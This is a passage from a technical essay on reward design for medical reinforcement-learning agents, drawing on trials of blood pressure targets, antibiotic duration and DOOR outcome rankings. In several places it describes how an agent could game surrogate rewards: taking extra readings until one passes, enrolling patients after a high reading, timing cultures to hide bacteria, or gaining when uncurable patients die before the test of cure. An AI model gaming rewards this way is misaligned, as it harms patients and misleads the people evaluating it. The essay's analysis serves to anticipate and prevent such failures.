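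It is unclear how much of the harm came from the drug itself and how much from the blood pressure targets. The first trial aimed for a MAP of 70 over three days, while the second allowed up to 90 for a week or more. *Bench to bedside review*, a later article on nitric oxide in sepsis, notes that questions about dose and blood pressure management sustained interest in the approach. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that excessive narrowing of the vessels may explain the cardiovascular deaths, which is consistent with either cause. That review also describes TRIUMPH, a trial of the same compound in 398 patients whose shock came from a failing heart. Blood pressure again rose, but patients did no better, and the investigators stopped the trial for futility. *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock* reports that this kind of drug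 restored blood pressure but not kidney function in sheep with septic shock.

Mean MAP and time above 65 would have differed little between the groups in the first trial, because staff kept both at the target. The vasopressor-free score would have favoured 546C88. A common refinement, which rewards MAP and subtracts a penalty for each unit of noradrenaline, would also have favoured it, because the drug let doctors use less noradrenaline and the penalty would not have applied to 546C88 itself. Cardiac output would have given a warning, but only in a simulator that computes flow and resistance separately rather than predicting MAP directly from the dose.

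### Higher and lower targets in septic shock

Ordinary vasopressors raise the same question without an unusual drug to blame. Three randomised trials compared higher and lower MAP targets.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target | Lower target | Deaths, higher against lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM (France, 2014) | 776 with septic shock | 80–85 | 65–70 | 36.6% against 34.0% at 28 days |
| 65 Trial (UK, 2020) | 2,600 aged 65 or over with low pressure from widened vessels | Usual care | 60–65 | 43.8% against 41.0% at 90 days |
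| OPTPRESS (Japan, 2025) | 518 aged 65 or over with septic shock | 80–85 | 65–70 | 39.3% against 28.6% at 90 days |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first two trials. The difference in OPTPRESS is too large for that, although the investigators stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate effects. None of the three trials supports rewarding an agent for raising MAP from 65 to 85 in septic shock. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline recommends an initial target of 65 over higher ones.

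Higher targets require more vasopressor, which has side effects. In SEPSISPAM, 6.7% of patients in the higher-target group developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 2.8% in the lower-target group. But among patients with chronic hypertension, fewer in the higher-target group needed dialysis or similar kidney support (31.7% against 42.2%), which makes sense if their organs had adapted to high pressure. This would also be a good reason to train an agent to set individual targets. However, patients with chronic hypertension in the 65 Trial did no worse on the lower target, so a designer shouldn't treat the SEPSISPAM result as settled when writing a reward.

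These trials tested the pressures staff were told to aim for, which can differ from the pressures patients reach. Patients whose MAP stays at 80 without drugs are usually less ill than those who need a large dose to get there. Higher pressure can therefore be associated with better survival in hospital records even if aiming higher has no benefit or causes harm. A simulated patient trained on such records may reproduce this association and reward the agent for raising blood pressure.

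### Two published agents

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, include a blood pressure range in the reward. Their agent, EZ-Vent, learned from records of patients on ventilators. It chooses low, medium or high levels of three settings: the oxygen fraction, the size of each breath, and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. At each step before the last, it receives a reward of $b$ if mean arterial pressure (MAP) is between 70 and 80 mmHg and a penalty of $b/2$ if it isn't. A similar rule covers blood oxygen, and a larger reward or penalty at the end depends on whether the patient leaves hospital alive. The researchers tuned the sizes of all three reward terms during training.

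This rule gives a MAP of 67 the same penalty as a MAP of 45. The lower-target groups in SEPSISPAM and OPTPRESS had a target of 65 to 70 and did at least as well as the higher-target groups, so the rule would penalise EZ-Vent for care that those trials support. The pressure term also sums to zero when a patient is in range for a third of the steps. Above that share, the total grows with the number of steps, so EZ-Vent earns less from this term when a patient comes off the ventilator early.

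The length of a step also affects the reward. EZ-Vent normally uses four-hour steps and averages the readings within each one. Patient B's first four readings were 50, 60, 90 and 95, which average 73.75, so the system would earn the full reward for those four hours even though none of the readings was in range. Patient A's average of 64 would bring a penalty. The system shortens steps to as little as an hour when oxygen levels or blood acidity cross a danger threshold, but not when blood pressure does. Shorter steps also bring more rewards per hour, so four one-hour steps in range earn four times as much as one four-hour step in range.

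Liu and colleagues rightly make hospital mortality their primary outcome and report the share of readings in the "optimal" range as a secondary one. They estimate that this share would be 31.1% in one database and 41.2% in another under the learned policy. They also include each patient's vasopressor dose in the agent's state, so it can distinguish a MAP of 75 on a high dose from the same reading without vasopressors.

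*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) treats blood pressure as an action the agent chooses. The study took 2,745 patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital database and split their first 72 hours into two-hour steps. At each step, the agent picks one of six ranges for mean arterial pressure and one of six for temperature. The reward is 50 for survival to 28 days and −50 for death, with a small term for changes in the SOFA organ-failure score. The researchers estimated survival at 88.0% under the learned policy and 81.1% under the clinicians.

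Doctors cannot set a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) directly. They can give fluid or noradrenaline, reduce a sedative, or relieve the pressure inside the skull, and each of these may bring MAP to 90 but affect the patient differently. The study inferred the clinicians' choices from the measured values. If a patient was bleeding to death with a MAP of 55, the study treats this as the clinicians choosing the range below 70, and the algorithm learns that this choice is often followed by death. Very high readings can mislead in the same way, because dangerous swelling in the brain can drive blood pressure up. As a result, the algorithm rates most highly whichever range survivors tended to be in.

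The study's listed variables don't include vasopressor doses, so the agent couldn't distinguish a patient who held a MAP of 90 unaided from one who needed drugs to reach it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes perfect execution of each action and leaves out surgery and ventilator settings. They argue that measurements such as lactate stand in for some of the missing information, and that their evaluation method corrects for differences between the policy and clinicians. But that correction only reweights the recorded choices, so it doesn't solve the problem of treating a blood pressure reading as a clinician's choice.

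The study's own figures give further reasons for doubt. Its counts show that the learned policy chose a MAP of 87.5 to 95 in about 95% of decisions, compared with 16% for clinicians, and a single temperature range in about 93%. That is close to one rule for all patients, although the paper presents the method as a way to personalise care. The method also underestimates survival under the patients' own clinicians. About 83% of the MIMIC-IV patients survived to 28 days, which is above the method's confidence interval of 80.4% to 81.8%. Because the evaluation is off by about two percentage points on a known result, it is weak support for the predicted gain of seven points.

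A higher target may still be right after a brain injury. Blood flow to the brain depends on the difference between MAP and the pressure inside the skull, so the sepsis trials don't rule this out. In a reinforcement learning study, the agent could choose drugs and fluids, with MAP as part of the patient's response. The agent could also choose a MAP target, provided that the records include the target the doctors ordered, which can't be determined from the readings alone.

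### Hypertension over years

The case for rewarding blood pressure is much stronger in long-term hypertension, because large trials have assigned people to different targets and compared their outcomes. SPRINT, published in 2015, enrolled 9,361 Americans at raised cardiovascular risk but without diabetes, and assigned them to a systolic pressure (the upper cuff reading) either below 120, the strict target, or below 140, the standard one. After a year the groups averaged 121 and 136. Heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related deaths occurred at a rate of 1.65% a year in the strict group and 2.19% in the standard group, which is 25% lower with the strict target. In the strict group 155 people died from any cause, compared with 210 in the standard group.

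ACCORD BP, published in 2010, had compared the same targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes. The gap in pressure was almost as large (119 against 134), but the main events fell only from 2.09% to 1.87% a year, a difference that could be due to chance. Strokes did fall, from 0.53% to 0.32% a year. Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *Two Blood Pressure Targets Went Head-to-Head in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a much bigger trial that found a clearer benefit. Researchers at 145 clinics in China assigned 12,821 adults with diabetes to the usual target or one below 120, and the strict target led to 21% fewer cardiovascular events. ACCORD BP's result is statistically compatible with a reduction of that size, so the trial may have been too small to detect one.

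Strict targets also did harm. In SPRINT, 4.1% of the strict group had serious acute kidney injury, compared with 2.5% of the standard group, and serious episodes of low blood pressure and fainting were also more common. Over the trial's roughly three years, for every 1,000 people treated, about 16 fewer in the strict group than in the standard group had a main cardiovascular event, and about 16 more had serious kidney injury. In ACCORD BP, doctors attributed serious adverse events to treatment in 3.3% of the strict group and 1.3% of the standard group. A reward based on blood pressure does not measure these harms, and it rises even when a patient's pressure drops so far that the patient faints.

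The form of the reward therefore matters even when the surrogate is good. Paying one point for each mmHg of reduction treats a fall from 160 to 150 as equal to one from 115 to 105, and nothing in these trials supports the second. A reward for reaching a target has no incentive to go lower, but it creates a different problem. Moving a patient from 141 to 139 earns everything, and moving one from 190 to 150 earns nothing, although the second patient probably benefits far more. A designer could pay for each mmHg down to the target, stop there, and charge for readings that are too low:

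$$\text{reward} = -\max(0,\ s - 120) - c \times \max(0,\ 100 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the average systolic pressure over some weeks and $c$ sets how much worse low pressure is than high. The limits of 120 and 100 are only examples, and a frail patient who faints on standing would need different ones.

Rewarding the prevention of cardiovascular events would track patient benefit more closely than rewarding lower blood pressure. But these events occur at a rate of about 2% a year, which is even lower than the death rate on placebo in CAST, so most groups of one-year runs would again have no events and therefore no differences in reward for the agent to learn from. Training on blood pressure is one of the better uses of a surrogate, as long as evaluators then count the events and harms over simulated decades.

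### What counts as a reading

The trials' targets depend on how staff measured blood pressure. In SPRINT, participants sat quietly for five minutes, then an automated cuff took three readings and averaged them. Routine clinics often skip the rest period and take one reading, which tends to be higher. An agent that aims for 120 on routine clinic readings would therefore lower patients' blood pressure further than SPRINT did.

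Many people have higher blood pressure in front of a doctor than at home, and some have the reverse. *A Nudge Theory–Based Mobile Health Intervention for Self-Management*, a pilot study of a Chinese app, follows national guidance and counts pressure as controlled at home if it is below 135/85, whereas the usual clinic threshold is 140/90. If a simulator mixes home and clinic readings, an agent can appear to improve patients' blood pressure by moving their measurements from the clinic to the home.

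Random variation causes more trouble because patients usually enter a programme after a high reading. Suppose true systolic pressure in a population averages 135 with a standard deviation of 15, and a single reading varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. Somebody whose first reading is 160 probably has high blood pressure and was probably also measured on a bad day. The best estimate of that person's true pressure is

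$$135 + \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 10^2} \times (160 - 135) \approx 152$$

The next reading will be about 8 mmHg lower on average even without any intervention, because of regression to the mean. Averaging six baseline readings taken on separate days reduces the expected drop to less than 2 mmHg.

GRPO largely avoids the problem because all its runs of a case start from the same reading, so the false improvement is the same in each and cancels out when the runs are compared. The problem also affects reports of how far blood pressure fell among an agent's real patients if there is no comparison group.

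An agent that decides when to measure can also exploit the noise in the readings. If a patient's true pressure is 145 and the reward requires the latest reading to be below 140, a single reading passes 31% of the time. An agent that can order up to three readings on different days, and stop as soon as one passes, succeeds 67% of the time without treating the patient. Fixing the measurement schedule in advance or averaging all the readings prevents this.

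### Coaching apps and payment for results

Trials of coaching apps show how much the comparison group matters. Newswise's *AI health coach lowers blood pressure and boosts engagement in patients* describes a study that gave 141 people AI-based lifestyle advice by text message and app. Among those with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe kind, systolic pressure fell by 14.2 mmHg over 24 weeks. Everyone got the coaching, so the study can't show how much of the fall it caused. Stage 2 patients are also the most likely to have started with an unusually high reading, which could have fallen without coaching.

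A randomised trial by Persell and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They assigned 333 adults with uncontrolled hypertension to a conversational AI coach or a simpler tracking app, and gave both groups home monitors. Over six months, average systolic pressure fell from 140.6 to 132.3 mmHg with the coach and from 141.8 to 135.0 mmHg with the app. The coach's result would look like a success on its own, but *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* reports an adjusted difference of only 2.0 mmHg in its favour, with a confidence interval from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. The coached group did become more confident about managing their blood pressure. The trial dates from 2020 and its coach was far less capable than current language models, so it is weak evidence of how well a new one would do, but a trial of a new one would still need a comparison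 group.

Some apps have done better. *Digital therapeutics and mHealth applications in cardiovascular prevention* describes HERB-DH1, a Japanese trial in which nearly 400 people received standard lifestyle advice with or without an app. Systolic pressure averaged over 24 hours fell by 2.4 mmHg more in the app group, a significant difference. A portable cuff took the readings automatically, which makes the measurement less noisy and much harder to influence than a single reading. By contrast, *Real-world effectiveness of digital therapeutics for hypertension management*, a later study of the approved Japanese app, included patients with as few as one morning reading at the start. Its main outcome was the change in morning home pressure.

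A coaching agent could also be rewarded when patients take their tablets, since this comes before any fall in blood pressure. The BETTER-BP trial offered patients financial rewards for taking their medication. According to the American College of Cardiology's *BETTER-BP, GOFRESH & Healthy Family* (2025), 71% of them took it adequately over six months, compared with 34% of patients who were only monitored. Yet blood pressure did not improve significantly more in the rewarded group. An agent trained on adherence would still have earned a high reward for those six months. After the payments ended, adherence fell to 31%, close to the 26% in the comparison group.

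Some companies' earnings now also depend on measured blood pressure. In July 2026, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a payment programme called ACCESS, which pays organisations a recurring fee to manage chronic conditions using technology. Whether they receive the full fee depends on how many of their patients reach a health target or improve enough from their own starting point. *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the device maker Withings has set up a medical group to provide care under the programme.

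Paying for improvement rather than for reaching a target gives companies a reason to take on patients who start far above the target. But it also lets companies gain from a high starting reading. Suppose the goal were a fall of 10 mmHg and a company enrolled people based on a single reading of 160. With the figures from the earlier example, about 43% of them would meet the goal at the next reading without treatment. An agent trained to maximise such payments could learn to enrol people after a high reading, because that is much easier than lowering their blood pressure.

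Private Medicare plans have a similar incentive because their bonus payments depend partly on quality scores called Star Ratings. One measure is the share of members with hypertension whose latest reading of the year is below 140/90. If a member has several readings on that day, the plan may use the lowest systolic and the lowest diastolic, even from different readings. If three readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the lowest is on average about 4 mmHg below it. Hello Heart's *New AHA Hypertension Research* (2026) advertises the company's app to these plans as a way to influence their ratings before the yearly deadline, citing an average systolic fall of 14.5 mmHg. A simulator that used the Star Ratings rule as its reward would teach an agent to take extra readings on the last day a patient is measured each year.

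## Infection resolution as a reward

Doctors judge whether an infection has resolved by combining several signs, because no single measurement tracks it the way a blood pressure reading tracks hypertension. These signs appear at different times and can disagree. Trials have used at least six of them as outcomes.

| Outcome | What counts as success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | Fever, breathing or skin redness improves within two to five days | The infection can return once treatment stops |
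| Falling markers | Procalcitonin, a blood protein that rises in bacterial infection, drops by about 80% from its peak | The marker can fall while a pocket of infection remains |
| Bacteria no longer found | A follow-up culture grows nothing | Antibiotic left in the sample can stop growth in the laboratory |
| Test of cure | Symptoms have resolved at a visit set in advance, often one or two weeks after the last dose | Patients who died earlier have no visit |
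| No relapse | The same infection doesn't return within a set window, such as 30 or 90 days | A patient who dies can't relapse |
| Survival | The patient is alive on a fixed date | A survivor may still be infected |

Markers are especially unsafe as a reward if the agent can prescribe more than antibiotics. Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks an inflammatory signal, lowers C-reactive protein (another common marker) even when an infection is getting worse.

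### Definitions for three infections

The FDA's *Hospital-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia and Ventilator-Associated Bacterial Pneumonia* (2020) recommends that drug trials count deaths from any cause by a fixed day between 14 and 28, alone or together with complications such as sepsis. Resolution of symptoms, 7 to 14 days after the last dose, is only a secondary outcome. When the agency reviewed older studies to estimate how much antibiotics help, it found reliable data only on deaths. About 62% of patients died after late or inadequate treatment, compared with 20% on effective drugs. These figures come from different, non-randomised comparisons, but the gap is large enough to make death a usable training signal. At 20% mortality, the patient would survive all eight runs in only 17% of groups of eight.

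Death is too rare in milder pneumonia to be a useful outcome measure, so trials rely on symptoms. *Paediatric Antimicrobial Stewardship for Respiratory Infections in the Emergency Setting* describes a trial in children that defined cure at 14 to 21 days as improvement within four days, easier breathing, at most one fever spike and no further antibiotics. The last condition works when the prescribing doctors gain nothing from a better score. An agent that prescribes and is rewarded for the score could meet it by refusing a second course to a child who needs one.

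For complicated urinary infections, drug trials usually require both resolved symptoms and a urine culture with fewer than 1,000 bacteria per millilitre.

Trials of bloodstream infection differ more in the outcomes they measure. BALANCE, the largest trial of treatment length, counted deaths within 90 days. Trials of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and dangerous cause, often measure how long bacteria stay in the blood. *Early Dual Therapy Shortens Staphylococcus aureus Bacteremia in SABEDTIO Trial* (Sarwari, 2026) reports preliminary results in which 6% of patients given two intravenous antibiotics early had a prolonged bloodstream infection, compared with 16% of those given one.

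The CAMERA2 trial shows a risk of rewarding an agent for clearing bacteria from the blood. The trial added a second antibiotic to standard treatment for drug-resistant *S. aureus*. After five days, 11% of patients on the combination still had bacteria in the blood, compared with 20% on standard treatment. But 23% had acute kidney injury, compared with 6%, and deaths were no lower. An agent trained on that reward would have learned to add the second antibiotic.

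Regulators also disagree about when to measure the outcome of a skin infection. The US agency looks at whether the affected area has shrunk by at least 20% within two or three days, while its European counterpart looks at whether the patient is cured after treatment. *Improving Traditional Registrational Trial Endpoints* describes the ideal main outcome for these infections as unknown.

### Patients who die before the test of cure

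Suppose two policies each treat 100 patients.

| | Cured | Alive, not cured | Died | Cure rate among survivors | Cure rate, death as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 75 | 20 | 5 | 78.9% | 75% |
| Policy B | 72 | 14 | 14 | 83.7% | 72% |

Policy B looks better if the calculation excludes patients who died, because this removes many of the patients it failed to cure from the denominator. If deaths count as failures, policy A does better.

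The same mistake is easy to make in training code. A simulated patient who dies on day 5 never reaches a test of cure on day 21, so the run has no cure result. If the program drops runs with a missing result, it leaves out the patients who died before the test. If it gives −1 for a failed test and 0 when there was no test, the agent gets a higher reward when a patient it can't cure dies before the test.

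Counting death as failure fixes both problems, but it gives a death the same score as a lingering cough. A policy that cures 76 patients while the other 24 die would score higher than A.

### Tigecycline

Tigecycline is an intravenous antibiotic that the FDA has approved for complicated skin and abdominal infections and for pneumonia caught outside hospital. For these infections, its cure rates were generally similar to those of the comparison drugs. The FDA's *Increased risk of death with Tygacil (tigecycline) compared to other antibiotics* (2010) pooled 13 trials, including some for other infections. Of 3,788 patients on tigecycline, 150 died (4.0%), compared with 110 of 3,646 on other antibiotics (3.0%). After adjusting for differences between trials, the gap was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.2).

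The gap was widest in pneumonia that developed on a ventilator, where 19.1% died on tigecycline and 12.3% on the alternatives, although the number of patients was too small to rule out chance. The FDA never approved the drug for this use because too few patients recovered and too many died. A reward for cure would therefore have revealed the problem in these patients.

A reward for infection resolution would probably have missed the excess deaths in tigecycline's approved uses. *Tygacil (tigecycline)* describes a later analysis of ten trials, limited to those uses, in which 66 of 2,640 patients (2.5%) died on tigecycline and 48 of 2,628 (1.8%) died on other drugs. In 2013 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. In a trial with 400 patients per group and an 85% cure rate, the margin of error on the difference in cure rates is about 5 points, so an excess of 0.7 points in deaths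 would be too small to detect that way. Comparing deaths directly would take about 6,700 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Simulating that many patients is feasible, but it would reveal the difference only if the simulator reproduces whatever caused the deaths.

Nobody knows for certain what caused the additional deaths among patients given tigecycline, and the drug's boxed warning does not identify a cause, The Hospitalist reports. The FDA thought that most of the deaths probably came from the infection getting worse. It suggested that tigecycline may be at a disadvantage in severe infections because it generally stops bacteria multiplying instead of killing them. *Tigecycline Graduates to a Black Box* mentions a suspicion that the dose was too low in a trial of 945 patients with hospital pneumonia. A simulator that models drug concentration could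 capture the effect of a low dose, but it would also need to model the patient's immune system to capture the disadvantage of only stopping bacterial growth.

### Desirability of outcome ranking

Since cure and death can point in different directions, some trialists rank patients by their overall result. Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) puts each patient in one of several ordered categories, such as cured, alive but not cured, and dead. It then compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, give the measure as

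$$\text{DOOR probability} = \frac{\text{pairs the first group wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{n_1 \times n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of patients in the two groups. A result of 50% means that neither group tends to do better.

Pairing each of the 100 patients under policy A with each of the 100 under policy B gives 10,000 pairs. A wins a pair when its patient is cured and B's is not (75 × 28 = 2,100), or when its patient is alive but uncured and B's has died (20 × 14 = 280). Another 5,750 pairs are ties, each counted as half a win. The DOOR probability for A is (2,380 + 2,875) / 10,000, or about 52.6%.

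The categories can also include harms. Hamasaki and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for complicated urinary infection. They counted three bad events short of death: no clinical response, an infectious complication, and a serious adverse event. Treatment failed in 21.7% of patients on doripenem and 30.2% on levofloxacin, so a reward for cure would clearly favour doripenem. But infectious complications were more common on doripenem (6.1% against 1.3%), as were serious adverse events (6.7% against 3.7%). The DOOR probability was 51.0% (confidence interval 47.6% to 54.3%), so neither drug was clearly better overall. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* found that patients on the combination in CAMERA2 had a 54.5% probability of a worse result. This difference is also compatible with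 chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the blood culture results.

DOOR's main weakness is that it ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. For example, a policy C that cures 80 patients, leaves 4 alive but uncured, and loses 16 has a DOOR probability of 51.0% against A, so it rates slightly better than A despite 11 more deaths. Hamasaki and colleagues recommend a second analysis that grades each category from 0 for death to 100 for the best result. If being alive but uncured is graded above about 31, A comes out ahead of C. Choosing that grade is a value judgment, but the analysis makes it visible.

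Tiebreakers can be more misleading. The most common one, according to *Beyond Accuracy*, is days on antibiotics, with fewer days winning. Suppose a short course cures 80 of 100 patients and 20 die, while a long course cures 85 and 15 die. The DOOR probability for the short course is 47.5%. If the short course wins every tie between two cured patients, the probability rises to 81.5%, even though five more patients die. SHORTEN-2, a trial of treatment length for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the blood, uses this tiebreaker in its main outcome, though *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days* also includes a planned analysis without it.

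The order of the categories is also debatable. SHORTEN-2 ranks cure followed by a relapse above cure with a severe adverse event, and some patients would surely reverse them. *Development of a Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)* describes focus groups in which 62 patients, parents and clinicians ranked the possible outcomes of a skin infection. Whoever sets the order should do it before seeing the results. Aronin, Dunne and colleagues (2023), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, applied the method to a trial in which their company's antibiotic, sulopenem, had narrowly missed the FDA's standard for cure.

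A DOOR probability compares two groups, so it can't serve directly as one patient's reward. With GRPO, a designer could instead score each run of a case by the share of the other runs that had a worse outcome, counting ties as half. Using the grades is simpler, and unlike the ranking, it lets the designer penalize a death much more than a failed cure.

### What a cure-only reward misses

A reward based only on cure would score a short and a long course of antibiotics the same if they cured equally well, even if the long course caused more side effects. In a trial of bone and joint infections, surgeons removed infected tissue and implanted an antibiotic, and patients then took antibiotics by mouth or drip for either at most 7 days or at least 4 weeks. In *Implanted Antibiotic Reduced Systemic Regimen for Orthopedic Infection*, Bender (2026) reports that the two groups did equally well over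 12 months. But *Short or Long Antibiotic Regimens in Orthopedics* reports that 45.2% of the long-course group had possible side effects at six weeks, compared with 17.2% of the short-course group. Patients knew which course they were on, which may have affected what they reported, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points.

BALANCE is a harder case. It assigned 3,631 patients with bloodstream infections to 7 or 14 days of antibiotics. By day 90, 14.5% of the 7-day group and 16.1% of the 14-day group had died, as Healio's *Trial* (2024) reports. The Bottom Line's *BALANCE*, a summary on a critical care review site, gives the other outcomes:

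| | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Relapse with the same organism | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| New resistant organisms | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Median antibiotic-free days by day 28 | 19 | 14 |
| Median days in hospital | 10 | 11 |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. A reward for avoiding relapse would, if anything, favour 14 days, doubling the length of treatment with no demonstrated benefit. The simplest correction is a small penalty for each day of antibiotics.

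The usual argument for penalizing antibiotic use is that antibiotics promote resistance and kill harmless gut bacteria, which lets *C. difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea, take over. *Sepsis Stewardship* holds that these risks rise with every extra day. It cites a study of patients with suspected ventilator pneumonia but negative cultures, in which drug-resistant bacteria appeared in 7.5% of those who stopped antibiotics early and 35.7% of those who continued. That study was observational, and BALANCE found no such benefit, but BALANCE could not have measured the spread of resistance to other people because patients in both groups shared the same hospitals.

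A penalty for each day of treatment also needs an exception for infections that require longer treatment. BALANCE excluded *S. aureus* and infections of heart valves and bone, so it provides no evidence about shortening treatment for them. A reanalysis of five trials suggests that *Pseudomonas* may be another exception. IDSA Reporter's *Shorter antibiotic courses may carry risks in Pseudomonas bacteremia* (2026) gives an estimated risk of death 28% higher with 7 days of treatment than with 14 for *Pseudomonas*, but 17% lower for other gram-negative bacteria. The researchers put the probability of real harm in *Pseudomonas* at between 66% and 86%, depending on their assumptions. An agent trained on simulated patients who all respond like the average patient in BALANCE would never learn to treat *Pseudomonas* differently.

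*Possible reluctance to shorten antibiotic duration in Gram-negative bacteremia* argues that measuring only 90-day mortality can miss abscesses and relapses that send patients back to hospital. In one earlier trial, 5.2% of patients on the short course had complications such as abscesses, compared with 3.4% on the long course, but the difference was too small for that trial to confirm.

### Agents that choose antibiotics

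*Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer, is well suited to a cure reward because a breath test some weeks after treatment shows whether the infection is gone. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes an agent that learned from a European registry to choose each patient's first treatment, with the aim of raising the eradication rate. The agent makes essentially one decision per patient, which mostly avoids the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. A reward based only on eradication does not account for antibiotic resistance in other people.

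Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, put that wider cost into the reward. Their simulated ward has 200 patients for 30 days, and bacteria spread between them by contact and through the surroundings. Each day the agent picks one of three invented drugs for each patient. In every infected patient, susceptible and resistant bacteria compete, and resistant ones grow more slowly when there is no drug. For half of the simulated prescribers, the reward for each patient is

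$$1.9 \times \text{treatment} - 1.8 \times \text{resistance} - 0.3 \times \text{cost} - 0.1 \times \text{adverse}$$

$$\text{resistance} = 0.4 \times (\rho_i + 20\,\rho_{\text{ward}}^2)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of the patient's bacteria that are resistant and $\rho_{\text{ward}}$ is the average share across the ward. The treatment term rises as the number of bacteria falls. Other prescribers have different weights, but all share one policy.

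The trained agent ended with an average resistant share of 48.2%, compared with 62.6% when the program chose drugs at random. It cured 48.2% of infected patients, compared with 32.9% under random prescribing. It chose the strongest drug in 57% of its decisions, more often than chance. Random prescribing is a weak baseline, but policies that Lee and Liu trained with other resistance penalties also beat two fixed rules, matching the drug to severity and banning the strongest drug.

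The agent learned to save the strongest drug mainly for severe infections, but the reward largely specified this behaviour. The treatment term includes a bonus of 15 for giving the drug to a severely ill patient and a penalty of 80 for giving it to a mildly ill one. After weighting, the bonus is worth 28.5 points, while the resistance penalty can't exceed about 15, even if every bacterium on the ward is resistant. Lee and Liu acknowledge that these terms favour the pattern.

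It's also unclear how much the agent learns about harm to others. Suppose the ward average is 48% and one patient's bacteria go from all resistant to none of them resistant. That patient's own share, $\rho_i$, falls by 1, while the ward part of the penalty falls by only about 0.1. But the ward part falls by about 0.1 for each of the 199 other patients too, a total reduction of about 19. If training credits a prescription only with its own patient's reward, it leaves out nearly all of that reduction. Adding up the rewards across the ward would include it.

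A heavier resistance penalty did not reliably help. The policy with the highest penalty almost stopped using the strongest drug, but ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the policies with lower penalties. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections then lasted longer and had more time to spread. They trained only one policy at each setting, so the result could be due to chance variation in training.

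### What the program knows and the clinician doesn't

Lee and Liu's program counts a patient as cured once the bacterial load drops below 10,000, even if it rises again the next day. Initial infections have a load of about 101,000, so a roughly tenfold fall is enough. Doctors would not call this a cure, and they could not test for it because the test depends on the exact number of bacteria in the body. No patient leaves the ward in the recorded episodes, through either recovery or treatment failure, so the program never has to count a death.

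The agent also receives the exact load as an input, which is a more serious obstacle to using it. A hospital gets a culture result a day or more after taking the sample, and often the culture grows nothing even though the patient is infected. *Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations* takes a more realistic approach in a simpler setting. Its agent controls a bacterial population's exposure to antibiotics using measurements such as the growth rate, and cannot observe damage inside the cells.

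A designer can let the reward use hidden information while restricting the policy to what a clinician would have. Scoring on true clearance is safer than scoring on a simulated culture, because an agent can exploit the culture's errors. Suppose a policy clears 80 of 100 urinary infections, and properly timed cultures detect 90% of the remaining 20. The cultures will show 82 patients as clear. If the agent takes the samples while antibiotic is still in the urine, and detection falls to 50%, they will show 90.

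But clearing the bacteria doesn't always help the patient. Many older people carry bacteria in their urine without symptoms, and most of them do not benefit from antibiotics. An agent rewarded for eliminating every bacterium would treat them all. A reward based on symptoms can also mislead. In a recent trial of 308 patients with recurrent *C. difficile*, treatment counted as successful if diarrhoea stopped and stayed away until day 59. Emily McDonald, a trialist, discusses the trial on the podcast Communicable's *Quarterly catch-up (October 2026 edition)* (2026) and points out that such patients often get diarrhoea for other reasons.

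For most infections, a simulated cure should require that the patient is alive, that symptoms caused by the infection have gone, and that the infection doesn't return within a fixed window after the last dose. Unlike a real trial, the program can check all of this for every patient. *Development and Analysis of a Novel DOOR Endpoint for Complicated Intra-abdominal Infections* reviewed ten trials and found that they defined "indeterminate" results differently. So before comparing a simulated cure rate with a trial's, a designer has to apply that trial's rule for indeterminate results and missed visits to the simulated patients.

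## Adverse events as a penalty or a limit

In the CAMERA2 trial, adding a second antibiotic cleared bacteria from the blood sooner but caused more kidney injuries. To train an agent to weigh these results, a designer must define kidney injury precisely enough for a program to count it. The designer can then subtract points from the reward for each injury or set a limit on how often injuries may happen.

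### What counts as an adverse event

US regulations for drug trials (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*) define an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". For example, a patient who breaks a leg while taking an antibiotic has had an adverse event. The event is called a suspected adverse reaction if evidence suggests that the drug caused it, and an adverse reaction if the drug did cause it.

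An adverse event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital admission or longer stay, lasting disability, or a birth defect. Doctors can also class other important events as serious. Severity is graded separately, and cancer trials usually use the grades in the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe but not immediately life-threatening, 4 life-threatening, and 5 death. A moderate rash that keeps someone in hospital overnight is therefore serious in the legal sense, even though a severe migraine that passes at home is not.

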